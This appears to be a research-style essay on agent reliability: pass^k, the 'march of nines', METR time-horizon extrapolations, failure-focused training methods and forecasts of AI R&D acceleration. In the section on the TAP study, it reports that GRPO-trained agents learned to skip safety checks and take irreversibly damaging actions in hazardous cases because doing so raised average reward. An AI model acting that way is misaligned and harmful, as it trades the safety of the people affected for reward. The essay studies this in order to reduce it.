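A model can become reliable on its training problems without becoming equally reliable on others. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, first-try success rose nearly twice as much on the training problems as on held-out ones. Testing on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems can also make a model look more reliable than it is. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on such problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled.

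A model may occasionally fail new problems that it can solve, and it may fail others almost every time. If 1% of users' tasks are of the second kind, average success can't be much higher than 99%, even if the model never fails the rest. More practice on training problems it has already mastered would do little to help with that 1%.

Current models differ in their main source of failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%, so many of its failures were on tasks it could do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.3% and a pass^20 of 46.9%, so most of its successes came from tasks it completed nearly every time. It completed the other tasks about one time in five.

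Even confirming each further nine on new problems takes ten times as many tests as the one before. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For agents, each attempt can involve several model calls. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that runs seldom reach the situations that cause the worst outcomes, such as a tool returning a wrong value. Testing with complete runs therefore uses almost all of the testing budget on other situations.

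### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a different account of the effort in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the path from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work." By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

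Both accounts can be right if they measure different kinds of work. Karpathy describes pockets of behaviour that engineers have to patch one at a time. Suppose a system fails in 10% of runs, and ten separate faults each cause failures in 0.9% of runs. Fixing all ten leaves a failure rate of 1%. If the next ten faults each cause failures in 0.09% of runs, fixing them leaves 0.1%. Each nine takes ten repairs, but finding a fault in the second set takes about ten times as many runs, because it appears about once in 1,100 runs instead of once in 110.

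A company with a growing fleet of cars may get that extra searching almost free, since customers do the driving, but in RLVR the developer pays for every rollout. For each further nine to cost the same as the last, either rollouts would have to become ten times cheaper or the developer would have to find failures ten times as efficiently. False rejections would also have to fall tenfold each time, or they would outnumber the real failures. And the faults found in training would have to be the ones that matter in use.

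Cheaper computation could supply the extra rollouts each nine needs, but it wouldn't make the verifier more accurate. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a job ten times as large will cost the same after about 15 months. Models could then gain nines at a steady pace, even though each nine needs ten times as many rollouts as the one before.

### Finding failures and training for consistency

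Some researchers deliberately look for failures. For each problem their model nearly always solved, Kim and colleagues took one of its rare wrong answers, cut it off at a point from which the model reached the right answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. Nearly every group of 16 attempts then contained both right and wrong answers. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% from training on the same number of new, medium-difficulty problems. A second round with fresh failures brought further gains.

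This method mainly teaches a model to recover from a bad start. If a model starts badly in 2% of attempts and recovers from half of those, it fails 1% of the time. Raising recovery to 90% would cut failures to 0.2%. The trained models recovered better, but they also became somewhat more likely to abandon a correct start. On MATH500, failures fell from 16.5% to 13.4%, a gain of only about a tenth of a nine. The developer still has to find each failure before reusing it, and 2,455 training problems produced none in 128 attempts each.

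Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, used a similar method during training. When most of a group of eight attempts succeeded, they restarted the model from partway through a failed attempt. When most failed, they restarted it from partway through a successful one. A 14B software agent trained this way reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time. In a test on mathematics, restarting only from successes sped up training by 13%, while restarting from both successes and failures sped it up by 92%. Revisiting failures on fairly easy problems therefore seems to have helped considerably. The software agents still solved fewer than half of their test tasks, so this is evidence about efficient training rather than high reliability.

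A developer can also train a second model to produce the first one's failures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) did this for offensive text, then trained the first model to make the outputs the second one found less likely. In a small test with two-token outputs, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced bad outputs quickly and then almost stopped, while this method kept reducing them at nearly the same average reward. The method needs about twice as many samples per training step.

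Another approach gives more weight to the failures that do appear. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on harmless requests that occasionally concealed a hazard, such as an action that would cause irreversible damage. Checking first prevents the damage but slightly lowers the reward every time. If checking lowers the reward by 0.2, and skipping the check lowers it by 1 in a tenth of cases, skipping gives the higher average reward. GRPO, which maximizes average reward, made all three models they tested less safe.

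Their method standardizes the rewards in a group and then gives rollout i the advantage:

advantage = 1 − G wᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−2 × standardized reward)

With right-or-wrong rewards and a group of 16 attempts, a lone failure gets a weight of −14.9 and a lone success only +1.0, whereas GRPO gives both a weight of magnitude 3.87. The rule therefore prioritizes removing rare failures over reinforcing rare successes. On one benchmark, an 8B model caused harm in 31% of hazardous cases before training, 86% after GRPO and none after TAP. On another, the figures were 92%, nearly 100% and 67%. A group with no failures still produces no update, and the team made hazards appear in 40% of training episodes so the model would meet enough of them.

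Consistency can also be part of the reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) has a model answer several paraphrases of one question and rewards each answer for resembling the others. This needs no answer key, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase would get the full reward. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) supplements the usual accuracy reward with one for agreement between answers to logically equivalent questions, so answers that are both correct and consistent score highest. Rewording a question that a model always answers correctly may also expose failures that repeating the original would not.

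## Whether converting occasional success speeds or caps agent reliability

If training keeps turning occasional success into reliable success, each generation of agents should be more dependable than the last. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newer models were much more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable.

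### Two years of agent releases

Each agent attempted every task five times. GAIA, a test for general assistants, supplied 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Another 26 were airline requests from τ-bench, which originally had 50 such requests, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

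Here p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures on a task score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three successes score 0.04. An agent can therefore be consistent but inaccurate. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that completes every task 60% of the time scores about 0.23 with five runs and 0.04 with very many.

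The overall reliability score also covers whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources on each run, whether it handles reworded requests and failing tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. This score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Agents' estimates of how likely they were to have succeeded did become noticeably more accurate.

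Consistency can stay low while training is still converting occasional successes into reliable ones. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, ten go from never solved to solved half the time, and another ten go from solved half the time to always solved. Accuracy rises by 10 points, but consistency stays the same because the first group's loss of consistency offsets the second group's gain.

The study covers a narrow range of tasks and uses one agent program for each benchmark. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded nearly every time on most of the business tasks it could complete at all. Astra was much more consistent than the agents Rabanser and colleagues describe, although the tasks were different.

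### Time horizons at higher success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Length means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

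For a task of length t, METR models an agent's success rate as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The 50% horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.595. At a 99% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/99 and the horizon is 19 seconds.

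Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 50% and 80% horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The last two columns below extend them with the formula:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90%, calculated | 99%, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17 minutes | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 25 minutes | 81 seconds |
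| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 39 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 18 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 68 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The estimate of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview has a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles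 roughly every 3.6 months.

The figures in the 99% column are extrapolated. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but its calculated 99% horizon is less than half as long. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens those at higher success rates, so the drop probably doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 became worse at short tasks.

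As a test, METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. With those values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of almost 4 minutes instead of 19 seconds.

Horizon estimates also depend on the curve used. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model when equipment fails, predicted success on unseen tasks about as well as METR's curve. For Mythos Preview, a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes, half the figure in the table. A model that fails one in 200 tasks, however easy, has no 99.9% horizon. METR notes that research on human reliability suggests people fail trivial tasks about that often.

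Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate can greatly change its time horizon, so the calculated 90% horizons of 17 to 25 minutes are especially uncertain.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the length of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

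If that is right, agents would gain each additional nine of reliability at regular intervals. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about 300 times its calculated 99% horizon, a gap of a little over eight doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would succeed 99% of the time on 17-hour tasks about two and a half years after they first succeeded half the time. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 15 months. This projection resembles Karpathy's march of nines, but it assumes that the curve keeps its shape at success rates where METR has hardly any data.

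### How small failure rates compound

An agent that has to get every step right needs a much higher success rate per step than for the task as a whole. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability qⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
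| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate. For example, increasing the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

In this model, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's measured 80% horizons are only a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, so agents fail short tasks more often than they would if slips were independent. Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of this. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from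 a fixed chance of slipping at each step, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors before they matter. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause a failure, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% without corrections. Teaching agents to recover from a bad start could make them much more reliable on long tasks, even if they make as many mistakes as before.

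### The argument that conversion speeds reliability

The argument for rapid progress has four premises:

1. Agents can already complete many tasks some of the time.
2. RLVR quickly raises success on tasks where attempts both succeed and fail.
3. The improvement carries over to similar tasks outside training.
4. On long tasks, a small improvement per step produces a large improvement overall.

The first premise is well supported. On a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and many of Kimi-K3's failures were on business tasks it completed in other attempts. Agents probably have occasional success on more tasks than such tests show, because METR runs each task about six times, and an agent with a 10% success rate has a 53% chance of failing all six.

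The clearest evidence for the second premise is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's fivefold rise in first-try success on AIME problems. The third premise is weaker, because in the longest run by Yue and colleagues, first-try success rose only about half as much on held-out problems as on the training problems.

Extending the improvement to work that no program can check is even harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent might occasionally do such work well, but training can't reinforce those successes unless someone or something can recognize them.

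A further objection is that Rabanser and colleagues found only small reliability gains over two years in which companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. But developers mostly train for average success and often drop problems a model has nearly mastered, so the slow progress may partly reflect what they trained for. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, which improved noticeably, while consistency may be harder to improve or may not yet be a target.

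They also argue that greater capability won't by itself make agents reliable. A model that succeeds at everything is consistent, but no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in practice, because a developer can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks.

Even making every occasional success reliable has a limited effect if the model never succeeds on many tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about half of METR's tasks of around two hours. If training made it perfect on the third of these tasks where its results were mixed, its average would rise to only about 67%, well short of 90%.

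### The argument that the supply runs out

That limit is the basis for the opposite argument:

1. RLVR mostly raises success on tasks a model can already complete occasionally.
2. Each task that becomes reliable reduces the number of occasional tasks left to convert.
3. Nothing else makes new tasks occasionally solvable fast enough to replace them.

If all three premises are true, reliability rises quickly and then levels off at the share of tasks the model could sometimes solve before training. The first premise fits most comparisons on standard mathematics benchmarks, but not the results from models that learned to combine skills in artificial puzzles. The second is almost a matter of arithmetic, except on tasks that training makes the model worse at.

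The third premise is the most doubtful. A better base model, worked examples, easier practice tasks that use the same skills, or better tools can bring new tasks within reach. Training can also do this, because an agent that becomes reliable at individual steps will start to complete longer tasks occasionally, which gives the next round of training new successes to reinforce.

The growth in time horizons suggests, but doesn't prove, that something replenishes the supply of occasional successes. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a 27% success rate on 17.4-hour tasks. Mythos Preview's 50% rate on tasks of that length could come from completing some of the same tasks more reliably, from completing tasks that Opus 4.5 never could, or from both. METR (2026) gives more direct evidence that the latest models can complete a wide range of tasks, stating that they failed to complete relatively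 few even in its enlarged suite. To find out how many of the completed tasks older models could never do, METR would have to give those models hundreds of attempts at each one.

### A toy model

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the third premise. Of 100 tasks, an agent completes 20 reliably and 30 occasionally, and it cannot complete the other 50. Each generation of training makes the agent reliable on 80% of the tasks it completed only occasionally.

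In the first version, nothing moves the other 50 tasks. In the second, 20% of the tasks still out of reach become occasional in each generation, and training can convert them from the next generation onwards:

| Generation | Reliable, no new tasks | Occasional, no new tasks | Reliable, with new tasks | Occasional, with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 44 | 6 | 44 | 16 |
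| 2 | 48.8 | 1.2 | 56.8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 65.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 50.0 | practically 0 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 50.0 | practically 0 | 92.8 | 1.8 |

The number of reliable tasks rises from 20 to 44 in the first generation, with or without replenishment. The second generation adds 12.8 reliable tasks with replenishment and 4.8 without it, so we can't tell from a large early gain whether progress will continue.

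Faster conversion doesn't raise the ceiling. If training converted only 40% of occasional tasks per generation and no new tasks came within reach, the number of reliable tasks would rise to 32, 39.2 and 43.5 in successive generations and still approach 50. The rate at which new tasks come within reach determines whether the agent can pass 50, and later how fast it improves. In the second version, the agent passes 90 reliable tasks in generation 9 and 99 in generation 19, so going from 90 to 99 takes about as many generations as reaching 90.

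Losses can lower the ceiling even when new tasks keep arriving. Suppose 3% of reliable tasks fall out of reach in each generation, much as training made models fail a few percent of the problems they could once solve. The second version then levels off at about 84 reliable tasks instead of approaching 100.

The toy model probably makes occasional tasks reliable too quickly. If an agent succeeds at these tasks half the time, the toy model's outcome consistency starts at 0.70 and rises after one generation to 0.94 without new tasks, or 0.84 with them. Rabanser and colleagues found no comparable rise over two years of releases. Real agents must still have many occasional tasks, either because training makes them reliable slowly or because new ones arrive nearly as fast as old ones become reliable. The toy model also treats "reliable" as a single category, although each additional nine of reliability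 on a task is harder to train than the last.

### What forecasters expect

Some forecasters expected reinforcement learning to speed up the growth of time horizons only temporarily. By their account, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. They argued, as Ord did, that companies could no longer expand it so cheaply once it took up a large share of their compute. They therefore expected growth to return to the earlier rate in 2026 or 2027. The gain from the faster period would remain, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 makes horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be.

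Faisal reports a 3.6-month doubling time, which shows no such slowdown by November 2026. But a trend fitted to many earlier releases would be slow to reflect a recent change, and the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress on well-specified tasks with a combined benchmark index. Scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 and have grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

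Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Those factors could include Anthropic's expansion of reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suggests is why the company's progress first sped up.

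Progress at twice the baseline rate is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in 2026, because the baseline period already included the first reasoning models. But the index measures benchmark scores, not whether an agent succeeds every time. Faster research could improve reliability by turning occasional success into reliable success more quickly. It could also produce better base models and training tasks, which would let agents succeed at new tasks and raise the limit on what they can learn to do reliably.

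Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects AI R&D to keep accelerating unless something stops it. He notes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. By a naive extrapolation, he says, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is possibly less than a year away. Others had expected a much smaller speed-up, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

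Epoch AI also finds that progress has clearly accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that reliability on real work is lower and slower to improve than benchmark trends suggest. Extending METR's trend, Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. From the companies' internal data, Naam derives actual 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the projection is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

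The 26.7-hour figure is projected from a benchmark index rather than measured by METR, whose own tasks are unusually well specified. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of real requests at every length are impossible or too vague to complete, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one objection to the comparison.

The success of OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the kind of work, according to data the company published in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. On an even mix of those last two kinds of task, their average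 success rate would be 52%, and making them perfect at the checks would raise it to only 62.5%.
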